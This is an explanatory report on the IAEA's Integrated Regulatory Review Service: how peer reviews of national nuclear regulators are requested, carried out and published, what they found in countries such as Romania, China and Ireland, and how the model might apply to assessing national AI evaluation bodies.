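# IAEA peer reviews of nuclear regulators as a model for assessing national AI regulators

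## What is a peer review of a nuclear regulator?

In a peer review of a nuclear regulator, regulators from other countries examine one country's nuclear safety authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, has organised these reviews since 1989, and since 2006 it has run them under the name Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). A government requests a review, and a team made up mostly of foreign regulators compares the country's laws and regulator with the IAEA's safety standards. The government then receives a list of findings, which it is free to act on or ignore.

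The mission to Jordan in November 2026 was at the small end of the usual range. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory framework* (2026), an executive of the Canadian regulator led the mission, which involved twelve experts from twelve countries and three IAEA staff. Jordan has no nuclear power plant, but it is considering small reactors. It has a research and training reactor, uranium deposits, and hospitals and factories that use radiation sources. The team praised the regulator's outreach to children about radiation safety and its mapping of radon gas in hard-to-reach places. It advised the regulator to carry out its core functions more consistently and to modernise its records.

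### The regulator's job

A nuclear regulator (the IAEA's term is "regulatory body") writes safety rules, reviews the technical safety cases of organisations that want to run a reactor or use a radiation source, decides whether to license them, inspects them, and takes action when they break the rules. The IAEA counts these as five core processes. In some countries one authority does all of this, while in others several ministries and agencies divide the work, for example with a health ministry in charge of hospital X-ray machines.

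The company that runs a nuclear plant carries the main responsibility for its safety, but peer reviewers examine the regulator because a country can have sound reactors and a poor regulator. If the designers and the operator did their work well, the reactors may run for years without trouble, with no visible sign that the regulator has too few engineers to check a calculation or lacks the legal power to order a shutdown. Such a weakness starts to matter when the operator makes a mistake or has a commercial reason to put off a repair. It also affects more than a fault in one plant would, since the same regulator usually oversees every plant in the country.

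A regulator can need attention even when no reactor is at fault, as in China. A 24-member IRRS team visited the country in July 2025 and found significant progress in nuclear safety regulation. The team also warned that the regulator's staff must grow with the country's rapidly expanding nuclear industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*.

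The IAEA reviews nuclear power plants and their regulators separately. It sends Operational Safety Review Teams to plants, and its *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) counts 227 of those missions and 167 follow-ups in a little over forty years. An IRRS team may also visit a plant, but it does so to watch the regulator's inspectors at work.

### Safety reviews and safeguards inspections

IAEA inspectors are best known for safeguards, which are separate from peer reviews of regulators. Safeguards inspectors check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, as they have promised. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. States must admit these inspectors under safeguards agreements, most of which the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. If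 a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA has less authority over safety. Under Article III of its Statute, it may write safety standards and must apply them to its own operations and to projects that it assists. *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS)*, an IAEA information sheet on the service, explains that the agency can apply them to a state's other nuclear activities only if that state asks. An IRRS team therefore needs an invitation, and it cannot order its host to change anything. Each state keeps the final responsibility for safety on its own territory, a point that IAEA documents about the service often repeat.

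Hosting a mission is voluntary except in the European Union, where the law obliges member states to host one every ten years. For other countries, the ten-year cycle is a recommendation. A Slovak official called the EU obligation, together with a parallel one for reviews of radioactive waste management, "a challenge" in the IAEA's *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight*.

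### What the standards demand

The IAEA publishes its safety standards in three tiers. Safety Fundamentals set out the objective and basic principles. Safety Requirements state the conditions that must be met, using the word "shall". Safety Guides describe ways of meeting those conditions, using "should". The standards bind a state only if it adopts them, typically in national law.

The main standard for an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission is General Safety Requirements Part 1 (GSR Part 1), which the IAEA describes as the "backbone" of the service. The current version dates from 2016 and contains 36 requirements. Some apply to the government and others to the regulator. This division matters because a regulator cannot pass its own founding law or set its own budget.

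The government must establish the regulator by law and give it the legal authority to do its work. In particular, nobody should be able to run a nuclear facility without the regulator's authorisation, unless the law exempts the activity.

The government must also make the regulator effectively independent. The regulator can still be part of the state, but it must be functionally separate from those who promote or operate the technology and able to make safety decisions without pressure from them. A regulator inside a ministry charged with expanding nuclear power would have difficulty meeting this requirement, whatever the integrity of its staff. GSR Part 1 also treats staff and money as part of independence. A regulator is not effectively independent if it depends on an energy ministry's goodwill for each year's budget or on the operator's engineers for its technical understanding.

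The regulator must employ enough qualified people for the number and kind of facilities it oversees. It may buy outside advice, and many regulators rely heavily on technical support organisations. It must still keep enough expertise of its own to judge that advice, because it remains responsible for the decision.

The requirements call for both planned inspections and inspections in response to events, some of them unannounced. The regulator must also have a policy for responding to violations in proportion to their seriousness, and the power to make the operator correct them. If the risk is serious enough, the regulator must be able to restrict or stop an activity.

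GSR Part 1 contains very few numbers. It sets no minimum budget or ratio of inspectors to reactors. It relies heavily on words such as "sufficient" and "adequate", and somebody has to decide what they mean for a country with one imported research reactor and for a country with dozens of power reactors. The IAEA leaves that decision to experienced regulators, which is the main reason the review is a peer review.

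### Neither an inspection nor an audit

In a peer review, practitioners from comparable organisations assess another organisation's work against agreed standards and their own experience, and advise on improvements. This differs from inspection, audit and accreditation. An inspector checks whether those under their authority have obeyed the rules, and can usually impose consequences. An auditor reports where an organisation meets fixed criteria and where it does not, and need not have done that organisation's kind of work. In accreditation, a recognised body formally attests that an organisation, such as a testing laboratory or a university, is competent to perform certain tasks, and can refuse or withdraw the attestation. An IRRS mission, the IAEA's peer review of a nuclear regulator, awards no certificate that the IAEA could later withdraw.

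In its information sheet, the IAEA calls the service "neither an inspection nor an audit" and describes it as mutual learning that accepts different ways of organising a regulator. The IAEA (2002) had already argued, in its guidelines for the IRRS's predecessor, that there can be no absolute measure of how adequate a country's regulatory practices are. Some countries have their own reactor designers, many plants and several licence holders, while others have a single reactor, possibly bought abroad, so their rules will reasonably differ. For that reason, and because each state is responsible for safety on its own territory, the IAEA considered it "neither realistic nor proper" to expect an international group to pass absolute judgment on a national regulator.

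The same guidelines tell reviewers that they can and should be judgmental when comparing a regulator with the international standards. A team can therefore tell a government that its inspection programme falls short of a particular requirement, but it does not declare the regulator fit or unfit overall.

In practice, these peer reviews are closer to audits than the IAEA's wording suggests. The 2002 guidelines describe a partly "compliance" based questionnaire that refers to individual clauses of the standards, and today's teams still tie each formal recommendation to an IAEA safety requirement. Hosts sometimes drop the distinction between a peer review and an audit. Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, told the public in *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026) that the experts had assessed whether the country's system "complies" with modern standards. The IAEA also uses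 grades elsewhere. In its separate database on radiation safety, 88 of the 112 member states with a published profile reach a level of compliance that the IAEA labels "satisfactory", "good" or "very good".

The choice of reviewers and what happens after the review distinguish the IRRS more reliably. The reviewers are mostly serving regulators, and the IAEA wants at least half of each team to have taken part in an earlier mission, either as reviewers or on the host's side. They have written procedures themselves, so they can recognise one that exists only on paper. They also belong to the same profession as the people they review, and a reviewer's own country may be the next host. After the review, the host decides what to do with their advice.

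### From separate teams to one service

The IAEA began reviewing regulators in 1989 with its International Regulatory Review Teams. The teams first looked at the regulation of nuclear installations, and in 1998 the IAEA extended the guidelines to radiation and radioactive waste safety. An IAEA staff member always led the team, whereas a senior regulator from a member state now leads an IRRS mission. Under the 2002 guidelines, the IAEA would make a report available unless the country objected, while today it encourages countries to publish.

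Other review services developed alongside these teams, with separate ones for the control of radiation sources, the transport of radioactive material, emergency preparedness, and the physical protection of nuclear material against theft and sabotage. The IAEA came to see that these services overlapped. Each had to check whether the state had a proper law and a regulator able to apply it, so a country that invited several of them would answer much the same questions each time.

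The IAEA's safety department therefore designed a single service in modules, so that every mission could cover the common core and add whatever else the country needed. In 2005 it proposed this to the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty under which states review one another's safety reports. The IAEA's Board of Governors and General Conference supported the plan that year, and the IRRS started in 2006. The merger was incomplete, and the IAEA still offers separate reviews of emergency preparedness and of physical protection.

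Demand has held up since then. The IAEA's *IRRS Worldwide* counts more than eighty missions between 2006 and 2016. The hundredth was a review in Hungary (IAEA, 2018), and the IAEA's total for 2006 to 2024 is 149. At least four more have followed, including the visits to China, Lithuania and Jordan and one to Japan in January and February 2026 (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026), for a total of at least 153. The true figure is probably higher, because the IAEA had also planned missions to Hungary, Kenya, Norway, Spain, Thailand and Uganda for 2025.

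These totals are higher than the number of countries that have had a review. The count for 2006 to 2016 includes follow-up missions, in which a smaller team returns to see what the host has done, and the later totals very likely include them too. In 2024, for instance, the IAEA carried out four first-stage missions and three follow-ups.

Nuclear peer reviews are relevant to AI because governments have started to create AI evaluation bodies, which test advanced AI models or assess their risks, some with regulatory powers. Ministers and the public rely on these bodies' judgment, but no outside team routinely checks whether they have the authority, staff and independence they need. A voluntary peer review would be one of the easier checks to start, since it needs no new treaty and leaves every decision with the government that asked for it.

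## How does a mission work, from invitation to report?

An IRRS mission lasts about two weeks, but the host starts preparing for it two or three years earlier. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) set out the procedure, and the service's web page, *IRRS home*, summarises it. By the time the team of foreign regulators arrives, the host has answered a long questionnaire about itself, listed its own weaknesses and agreed with the IAEA on what the team will review.

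### The request and the scope

The government sends a formal request to the head of the IAEA's nuclear safety and security department, usually two to three years before the proposed date. The team will examine the government's laws and budgets as well as the regulator. The IAEA can also recommend a mission to a country that it thinks would benefit. After accepting a request, the IAEA appoints a staff member to coordinate with a liaison officer on the host's side. The whole mission is in English, so many hosts need translators and interpreters.

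Jordan already knew the procedure when it prepared for the mission of November 2026. It had hosted a first mission in 2014 and a follow-up in 2017, according to the Jordanian news site Khaberni (*14 خبيراً دولياً في الأردن.. مراجعة شاملة لمنظومة الأمان النووي والرقابة الإشعاعية*, 2026).

The scope of a mission has two dimensions. One is the list of regulatory subjects, which the IAEA divides into twelve modules.

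| Module | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | The government's responsibilities for safety |
| 2 | The country's part in international cooperation on nuclear safety |
| 3 | The regulator's responsibilities and functions |
| 4 | The regulator's management system |
| 5 | Authorisation, which includes licensing |
| 6 | Review and assessment of safety cases |
| 7 | Inspection |
| 8 | Enforcement |
| 9 | Regulations and guides |
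| 10 | Emergency preparedness and response |
| 11 | The interface between safety and nuclear security |
| 12 | Safety infrastructure in countries starting a nuclear power programme |

The other dimension is the list of facilities, activities and "exposure situations", which are circumstances in which people receive radiation, such as medical treatment or work in a mine with radon gas. Modules 1 to 4 are much the same for every country. For modules 5 to 9, the core processes, the team has to ask how the regulator handles each kind of facility and activity in the scope, because a regulator may inspect its research reactor thoroughly but hardly ever visit hospitals.

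A host has little choice about which modules a mission covers. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was considering inviting a second mission, its executive director for operations told the commissioners that a host must evaluate modules 1 to 11 whatever the scope (Gavrilas, 2024, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation*). The IAEA describes modules 11 and 12 as optional, so it is unclear whether the security module is required. Both accounts treat enforcement as mandatory, so a regulator that knows its enforcement is weak cannot ask the team to skip it.

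A government can leave some facilities and activities out of the review. The 2010 mission to the United States focused on operating power reactors and left out research reactors, radiation sources, fuel factories, waste sites and transport. The government should give the IAEA a reason for any exclusion, and the IAEA then calls the mission "limited-scope".

This freedom also has a limit. NRC staff considered asking for a mission solely on new technologies, such as small modular reactors and new kinds of fuel. According to Gavrilas, the IAEA replied that it could not support one because missions deal with types of facilities and activities, and the standards are not specific to new technologies. A host can still raise such a topic in the policy discussions held alongside the review, where the team and the regulator's senior staff discuss problems that many countries share. The host chooses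 most of the subjects, though the IAEA may propose some.

The areas that World Nuclear News lists for the Jordan mission correspond to modules 1 to 10. The list does not include module 12, even though Jordan is considering its first power reactors.

### The self-assessment

The host compares its own arrangements with the IAEA standards before the team does. The IAEA provides a method for this self-assessment, called SARIS (Self-Assessment of Regulatory Infrastructure for Safety), and supporting software. The self-assessment usually takes more than nine months.

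A national team first divides up the work, which may involve several ministries and agencies. It answers a set of questions for each module and further sets for the facilities and activities in the scope, and attaches documents as evidence. It then analyses the answers against the IAEA's safety requirements, writes conclusions and recommendations for its own country, and turns them into an initial action plan. The host should finish all this well before the mission. Module 12 has a companion method, IRIS, in the same software.

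The IAEA has cut the number of questions by 75 per cent since the 2010 mission to the United States, but Gavrilas still describes the exercise as resource-intensive. The NRC asked regulators that had recently been through a second or later review how it compared with their first, and nearly all said it took as much work or more. Several could not reuse their old answers without substantial revision because the questions, the standards or their own national rules had changed.

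The quality of the self-assessment greatly affects the review. A regulator that admits it has no written enforcement policy gives the team most of what it needs to write that finding. But if the regulator describes a policy that its inspectors ignore, the reviewers have only a few days to notice the discrepancy.

### Preparing the visit

Six to nine months before the mission, the team leader and the IAEA coordinator meet the regulator's senior managers and representatives of other organisations involved. They discuss the scope, the state of the self-assessment and possible policy topics, and agree on terms of reference. Jordan held this meeting early, about a year before the team came. *Jordan Prepares for IAEA Comprehensive Regulatory Review Mission on Nuclear Safety* (2025), a report by the state news agency Petra, dates the meeting and the signing of the terms to 25 October 2025.

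Two months before the mission, the host sends the IAEA its "advance reference material". This consists of the full self-assessment with the action plan, a summary for each module, and relevant documents such as laws and procedures. The coordinator distributes it to the reviewers. Each reviewer is responsible for part of the review and should arrive with a first opinion on that part.

The coordinator also recruits the team, either by inviting people directly or by asking governments for someone with particular expertise. Most members are senior regulators, and a few come from technical support organisations. The coordinator consults the host about the selection, and the IAEA says this is to avoid conflicts of interest. For example, a host might object to a reviewer whose employer has a contract with its regulator. Consultation also gives the host some influence over who reviews it, and the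 IAEA does not explain publicly how it handles objections made for other reasons.

A typical team has 12 to 21 international experts. The IAEA calls finding them a "continuous challenge", because every mission needs a new group of busy people whose employers can spare them. The IAEA has trained 120 reviewers in three courses and keeps their names in a database. It also offers an online course with a test after each part, and the team has a refresher session just before the mission starts.

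The twelve experts who went to Jordan came from Brazil, Canada, Croatia, Egypt, Finland, Lithuania, Pakistan, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland. Five of those countries (Croatia, Egypt, Lithuania, Poland and Portugal) have no operating power reactor on their territory. Jordan's regulator mainly oversees radiation sources, so reviewing it requires less experience with power reactors.

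### Two weeks on site

The day before the official opening, the reviewers compare their first impressions of the advance material. They then meet the regulator's senior management and government officials and start to collect evidence. They read documents, interview staff and officials, and watch the regulator at work in its offices and during visits to the facilities it regulates. They use the interviews and visits partly to check the host's self-assessment.

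Suppose the self-assessment describes a procedure for inspecting industrial radiography, in which workers use a strong radiation source to look for cracks in metal. A reviewer can read the procedure, ask an inspector to explain a typical inspection, and then accompany the inspector to a company. There the reviewer might see the inspector skip a required check of the storage area, which the reviewer could not have learned from the documents alone.

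The mission to Jordan ran from 31 October to 10 November 2026. Khaberni reported that in the first week the experts held technical meetings, reviewed documents, and visited official bodies and institutions that work with radiation. They looked at how Jordan licenses and inspects these institutions and how well the authorities coordinate.

The length of a visit varies little with the size of the country. The IAEA gives a range of 9 to 15 days, while Gavrilas treats two weeks as the standard everywhere. A country with a larger nuclear programme mainly gets a larger team, though team size also grows slowly. The 2010 mission to the United States had 20 experts for operating reactors alone, and NRC staff expected a review of everything the agency regulates to need only three or four more.

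### How the team words its findings

The reviewers make three kinds of formal finding, and the IAEA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the rules for each. They make a recommendation when something that an IAEA safety requirement calls for is missing, incomplete or poorly carried out. The report must identify the requirement. The recommendation must name whoever is responsible for acting on it and is worded with "should", as in "the government should amend the law". It may also refer to an IAEA code of conduct if the host has asked the team to use one.

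A suggestion proposes an improvement, such as a more efficient way to use the existing inspectors, and reviewers can make one even if they find no unmet requirement. It also names a responsible party and needs a documented basis, but the basis can be a safety guide, another relevant IAEA document or an international commitment. Suggestions use the wording "should consider".

In a mission report, the word "should" marks the more serious kind of finding, usually a gap between the host's arrangements and a requirement, which the standards express with "shall". "Should" is weaker in the standards themselves, where it marks only guidance.

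A good practice is an arrangement better than those generally seen elsewhere that other regulators could take as a model. It must do more than meet the standard well, and it needs a documented basis, as a suggestion does. If something deserves praise but does not fully meet these criteria, the team can record it as "good performance".

World Nuclear News reported seven points of praise for Jordan, all classed as good performance. Besides the work on public outreach and radon, the team praised the regulator's commitment to peer review and transparency, its accessible communication, and its promotion of radiation protection in industries that handle naturally radioactive material. The team also praised the regulator for recognising licence holders that do well and for matching emergency preparations for transport to the size of the risk.

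The team wanted Jordan to make its core functions more consistent, modernize its records, develop its management system further, and strengthen "specific" safety requirements and regulatory arrangements. Each of these four areas probably covers several recommendations and suggestions in the full report. That would be consistent with other countries' results, since follow-up missions between 2018 and 2022 dealt with 669 recommendations and suggestions, according to the IAEA, or roughly 45 for each host.

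### One finding, step by step

The American review of 2010 made only two recommendations, both about the NRC's management system. IAEA standards require a regulator to have such a system, which is a documented set of processes, from licensing to staff training, that fit together and serve its safety goals. A regulator without one may still make good decisions, but it relies on individuals to remember how things are done and has difficulty finding where its work goes wrong.

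The NRC had given the team a comprehensive self-assessment and many supporting documents. The 20 experts spent most of their two weeks at its headquarters, and also visited a regional office and two nuclear power stations, Limerick and Salem. Evidence of whether the agency has described how all its processes connect comes mainly from its documents and from what managers say about them. A visit to a power station can't show this, although it can show whether inspectors follow a process.

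According to Gavrilas's summary, the team recommended that the NRC describe its core and support processes across the whole organisation, in order to "confirm and document a fully integrated management system". The wording indicates that the team thought the NRC had plenty of processes but lacked a description showing how they formed one system. This was a recommendation because the standards required an integrated system. If the NRC had already met that requirement and the team had only seen a clearer way to set out the documents, the rules would have allowed only a suggestion. The team also recommended process maps, so that the NRC could periodically review how well the system worked as a whole. In 2014 a follow-up team judged that the NRC had dealt with the first recommendation, and the NRC completed the second in 2018.

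The team added 20 suggestions and 25 good practices. The American regulator may have had problems beyond its paperwork. A visiting team can establish relatively easily in two weeks that a document is missing, and can point to a clause in the standards that requires it. Showing that a regulator accepted a weak safety argument from an operator is much harder, because somebody would have to redo part of the technical assessment.

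### The report and its publication

The team drafts its report during the mission, and the host corrects factual errors in the draft. At the exit meeting, the team presents its conclusions and hands over the final draft. The public usually hears the main points at about the same time. On the day Jordan's first mission ended in 2014, for example, the IAEA (2014) announced a preliminary finding that the regulator was relatively new, had a high workload and was still trying to recruit, train and keep competent staff.

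After the team leaves, the host has a few weeks to check the facts again. The IAEA says findings usually do not change at this stage, and it aims to complete the report within two months of receiving the host's comments. World Nuclear News expected the whole process to take about three months for Jordan, so the government should receive its report in February 2027. The host then adds the team's recommendations and suggestions to the action plan it began during the self-assessment. The IAEA encourages the host to invite a follow-up mission within four years.

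The host also decides whether to publish the report, and many governments do. The NRC put its reports from 2010 and 2014 on its website, and the British government did the same with the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024). Jordan's first report, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the Hashemite Kingdom of Jordan* (2014), is also public. The IAEA's database *IRRS good practices* collects good practices from recently published reports for other regulators to use.

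Publication matters because the press announcements are general. Jordanians know that the 2026 team wanted stronger safety requirements in certain areas, but they do not know which areas, whether the team made a recommendation or a suggestion, or whether the regulator or a ministry has to act. A member of parliament would need the full report to ask a minister a precise question about those requirements.

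### What the procedure cannot see

A mission examines only a sample of a regulator's work. When a team reviewed the NRC in 2010, the United States had 104 power reactors, and the team visited two power stations. It could learn how the NRC's inspection programme was supposed to work and whether it worked that way on those visits, but not how well it worked at the other plants. A team also does not go back through years of licensing decisions. It may look at a few examples to understand the process, but it will not notice a bad decision outside those examples.

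The review team depends heavily on the host, which writes the self-assessment, supplies the documents and agrees to the scope. The team has no legal power to make the host hand over a file. Inspectors who know that foreign colleagues are watching will probably be more careful than usual. Experienced reviewers can partly allow for this because they have prepared for visitors themselves. They can also compare managers' accounts with those of junior staff, though they can spot a confused procedure more easily than a deliberate omission.

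Every recommendation must be based on a safety requirement, so reviewers cannot base one on personal preference or on their home regulator's habits. The same rule makes it difficult to record a serious problem that the standards do not cover, so the standards limit how demanding a review can be. NRC staff proposed leaving advanced reactors and fusion out of a second mission to the United States partly because the IAEA had no specific standards for them.

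The team gives no score. In its report on a follow-up mission to Latvia, the IAEA (2024) warns that the number of findings is "in no way a measure" of a country's safety infrastructure. A mission with a wide scope will tend to produce more findings than one limited to power reactors, and one team may combine in a single recommendation what another splits into three. Without a score, though, an outsider has no quick way to tell whether a regulator is improving. To learn how far Jordan's regulator has come since 2014, for example, an outsider will have to compare the two reports finding by finding, if Jordan publishes the second one.

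## What do missions find about regulators' capacity?

IRRS teams report much the same weaknesses in very different places. Regulators often have too few staff, or barely coordinate with another agency that shares their responsibilities. Some have never finished documenting how they work. Recent hosts include China, which has the world's second-largest fleet of power reactors, Romania, which has two, and Ireland, which has none. The IAEA also invited a team to review its own internal regulator, which oversees the use of radiation in the agency's laboratories.

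| Host | Dates | Foreign experts | IAEA staff | What the host regulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 30 October to 10 November 2023 | 16, from 15 countries | 3 | Two power reactors, research reactors, fuel production, waste, medical and industrial sources |
| IAEA | 30 September to 9 October 2024 | 10, from 10 countries | 2 | Radiation in its laboratories in Austria and Monaco, and in its projects in member states |
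| China | 12 days, ending 11 July 2025 | 20, from 17 countries | 4 | 59 power reactors and all other nuclear facilities and radiation sources |
| Ireland | 19 to 28 January 2026 | 11, from 10 countries | 2 | Medical, industrial and other radiation sources |

The IAEA missions to the three countries reviewed everything those countries regulate, including radiation safety, waste, transport, emergency preparedness and the interface between safety and security.

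### Too few people

Romanian law allowed the country's nuclear regulator, the National Commission for Nuclear Activities Control (CNCAN), 170 posts, but only 98 were filled when the IAEA's review team arrived, according to *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Romania* (2023). Nearly half the technical posts were vacant. CNCAN's managers blamed low pay and unclear career paths, which put off both young professionals and experienced specialists. The remaining staff often covered vacant posts as well as their own, and the team warned that they might burn out. In some key areas CNCAN had no spare qualified people, so a few departures could impair its core work.

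The government tried to solve this problem with a 2023 law that raised the limit to 200 posts, provided for higher salaries and let CNCAN finance itself from fees. But an austerity law later that year restricted staffing across the public sector, and could have removed all of CNCAN's vacant posts, including the new ones. The team recommended that the government put the first law into effect on time. It also recommended that CNCAN write a plan with hiring priorities, which it lacked, and set up systematic training. New staff learned the technical side of the job mostly from senior colleagues, which would be difficult to keep up if CNCAN suddenly hired dozens of people.

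China's regulator has to keep up with a fast-growing number of reactors. The country had 32 power reactors at the time of its previous IRRS mission in 2016. By July 2025 it had 59, with 32 more under construction and another 21 planned (IAEA, 2025). If China builds them all, its regulator will oversee three and a half times as many reactors as in 2016. The leader of the 2025 mission, a former head of the British nuclear regulator, expected the regulator to need a significant number of additional professionals in the coming years. According to the IAEA's announcement, the Chinese government has provided people and money so far. The announcement gives no staff numbers, so readers cannot tell whether staffing has kept pace.

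GSR Part 1 sets no staff numbers, so a team needs another standard for judging whether a regulator has enough people. In Romania, national law provided one by setting how many staff the regulator, CNCAN, was supposed to have. The team reviewing the IAEA's own regulator had less to compare against, or was at least more cautious. It asked the agency to review the regulator's resources and ensure it had enough people and money for its job, but did not specify the size of any shortage.

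*Belgium committed to nuclear safety, says IAEA* (World Nuclear News, 2023) reports that an IAEA team said Belgium needed to secure enough money and expertise for its regulator. The team that visited Bulgaria in November 2024 recommended improvements to the regulator's budget and staffing, according to the news agency BTA.

Two of the four teams praised their hosts for using AI. In China the team counted the regulator's AI tools as a good practice because they improved the efficiency of decision-making, safety oversight and knowledge management. The mission's policy discussions covered two topics, the effects of AI on regulation and the shortage of staff. In Ireland the team praised the generative AI policy of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates radiation risks to workers and the public. *EPA Update* (McEneaney, 2026), a presentation on the agency's work, lists no other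 good practice from that mission. Neither the presentation nor the IAEA's announcement on China includes a measured result, such as inspection hours saved or errors caught. The praise is evidence that experienced regulators approved of what they saw, but it doesn't show that AI can make up for missing inspectors.

### Independence in law and in practice

CNCAN, Romania's nuclear regulator, answers to the prime minister through the government's general secretariat, while the organisations that run the country's main nuclear installations come under other ministries, such as the energy ministry. CNCAN can suspend an activity, seize radiation sources or close a facility. Nobody can take a management post there within a year of working for a licence holder. The IAEA team concluded that CNCAN exercises its authority without undue influence, but it saw two possible problems. CNCAN needs the government's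 approval to change its organisational structure, and its money still came from the state budget.

Nearly all of this evidence is about legal arrangements. The team's section on independence describes no case in which CNCAN refused an operator's request or ordered a costly shutdown.

The staffing section of the same report gives a more practical reason for concern. CNCAN was short of money, so it relied on licence holders and international organisations for technical training. For nuclear power plants, the licence holder was Nuclearelectrica, which CNCAN regulates. An inspector who learned about a plant from its owner may still be strict with the owner, but may not know what the owner left out. The review team treated this as a training problem, although GSR Part 1 also makes it a matter of independence.

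The staff of the IAEA's internal regulator work for the organisation whose laboratories they regulate. The review team found the regulatory system well established. It also told the agency to consider formalising the arrangements that keep the regulator independent, which suggests that this independence had depended partly on custom and goodwill. The review was less external than usual, because the IAEA organised it and supplied two of its own staff. The ten foreign experts still produced a fairly long list of findings, and the agency has published the report on its website.

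Hungary's nuclear regulator reports directly to parliament. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the team that reviewed it found that this status "allows for" a high level of effective independence. The cautious wording is appropriate because, although ministers find it harder to pressure a regulator outside the ministries, its managers still have to decide whether to use that freedom.

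### Two agencies with one job

Apart from resources, the most serious problem the team found in Romania was in the oversight of hospitals and other users of radiation sources. CNCAN and the Ministry of Health both authorised and inspected them, under separate laws and without coordination. A licence holder could face twice the paperwork and inconsistent demands. The system also had gaps, and the team considered the country's radiation protection framework incomplete.

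CNCAN knew how to prevent this kind of overlap. It had agreements with other authorities, including a detailed protocol with Romanian customs on inspecting radioactive packages, which the team praised, but it had none with the health ministry. The team raised this with the government's deputy secretary-general, who arranged a high-level meeting with the ministry while the reviewers were still in the country. CNCAN could have asked for that meeting itself, but the presence of sixteen foreign regulators probably made it easier to get.

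Ireland's division of responsibilities is newer and clearer. Since the previous mission in 2015, the government has made the Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA) responsible for protecting patients from unnecessary radiation, while the EPA has kept responsibility for workers and the public. Hospitals therefore deal with both agencies. The team wanted the two agencies to set up a process for sharing information when they authorise medical facilities, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Mission Finds Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2026), a reprint of the IAEA's announcement.

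In Austria, an IAEA team advised the government to consider simplifying its fragmented system by merging several federal regulators, to make better use of its resources. Engineering News' *IAEA says SA nuclear regulator effective, but warns on control gaps* reported that South Africa's nuclear regulator was effective, but that a separate body, the health department's directorate for radiation control, could improve.

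Three of these four cases involve medical radiation. One likely reason is that radiation safety is a nuclear regulator's main purpose but only a small part of a health ministry's work.

### Unfinished systems and missing inspection plans

Even competent regulators often have incomplete management systems. The IAEA's regulator had not finished documenting its system or formally adopted its authorisation procedures. A team advised South Korea's regulator to develop more procedures and processes for its management systems.

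The Romanian report shows how such a gap can affect daily work. CNCAN's paper archive had long been full, so staff kept official records in their own offices, with nobody clearly responsible for each one. Some digital documents existed only on individual employees' computers, and backups were irregular. CNCAN also kept the country's official record of workers' radiation doses, which might be the best evidence of past exposure if a worker developed cancer twenty years later. That record was kept in plain spreadsheets without protection against loss or alteration.

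Ireland had no national dose register, and the team told it to create one. The team praised the EPA and HIQA for the international certifications of their management systems but found that the regulators needed a formal procedure for reviewing medical exposure. A certified system can evidently still lack a procedure that the IAEA standards require.

Three of the four missions gave advice on inspection planning. Under the standards, regulators should take a "graded approach", putting more effort into the facilities and activities that pose greater risks. The teams advised both CNCAN and the IAEA's regulator to develop inspection programmes on this basis. The team in Romania also asked for a formal way of qualifying inspectors. The team in China asked for a documented process for planning inspections of nuclear facilities.

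Despite the Chinese finding, inspectors there may still have planned and carried out inspections. Without a documented process, however, a regulator has trouble showing why it inspected one plant's cooling pumps this year and left another's until next year. The reason might be a careful judgment about risk or just habit. Documentation matters more when the number of reactors grows faster than the number of experienced inspectors, because new staff can consult a written method more easily than a colleague's memory.

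### No public count of findings

These cases suggest that shortages of staff and gaps in procedures are common, but measuring how common would require classifying and counting the findings of all the missions. The IAEA has done this for a different service, the Integrated Safety Assessment of Research Reactors (INSARR), which reviews the safety of the reactors themselves. *Findings from INSARR missions (2010-2020)* counts the 497 recommendations from 29 missions to 19 countries by area of review, such as management or operation. It concludes that research reactor organisations should pay more attention to leadership and management for safety, and that reactor safety committees need to become more effective. The IAEA has also published a longer study, *Analysis of Results from Integrated Safety Assessment of Research Reactors (INSARR) Missions*.

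Neither the IAEA nor any academic seems to have published a comparable count for the IRRS. The IAEA may have an internal one, since its page about missions between 2006 and 2016 said it was compiling information on their findings to develop its standards and help member states improve. It has also held workshops on the lessons of past missions, including one in October 2023. Regulators can look up their peers' strengths online, but there is no public equivalent for weaknesses.

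The IAEA's peer review programme is twenty years old, but outsiders cannot check whether regulators' staffing has improved since 2006 or whether different teams treat similar problems alike. They also cannot see whether so many countries fail a particular requirement that the IAEA should reconsider its wording. These are significant gaps. Claims that understaffing or a lack of independence is the most common weakness are based on a handful of reports and press announcements.

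A researcher could fill much of the gap, because many mission reports are public. The report on Romania, for instance, lists all its findings in an appendix and cites the relevant clauses of the standards in the main text. The most useful figure would be the share of missions examining staffing that found a problem with it. The total number of staffing recommendations would be less informative, because it depends on how each team divides up its findings. The sample would still leave out countries that never invited a team or did not publish its report, and these may well have the weaker regulators.

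### Why the number of findings cannot rank countries

The IAEA also warns readers at the front of its reports on Romania and the United Kingdom not to use the number of findings to compare countries. Canada received 20 recommendations and suggestions in 2019, according to the *2024 IRRS follow-up mission report*, a web page of the Canadian regulator, the CNSC. The United States received 22 and Bulgaria 44. A journalist comparing these totals might conclude that Bulgarian regulation is about half as good as North American regulation.

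The American review, however, had a much narrower scope, and scope can change the result even for a single country. Romania included the regulation of medical exposure for the first time in 2023, and the team identified the overlap between CNCAN and the health ministry, much of it in medicine, as one of the two main challenges. If the government had left medical exposure out again, the team would probably have reported fewer problems, even though patients would have been no safer.

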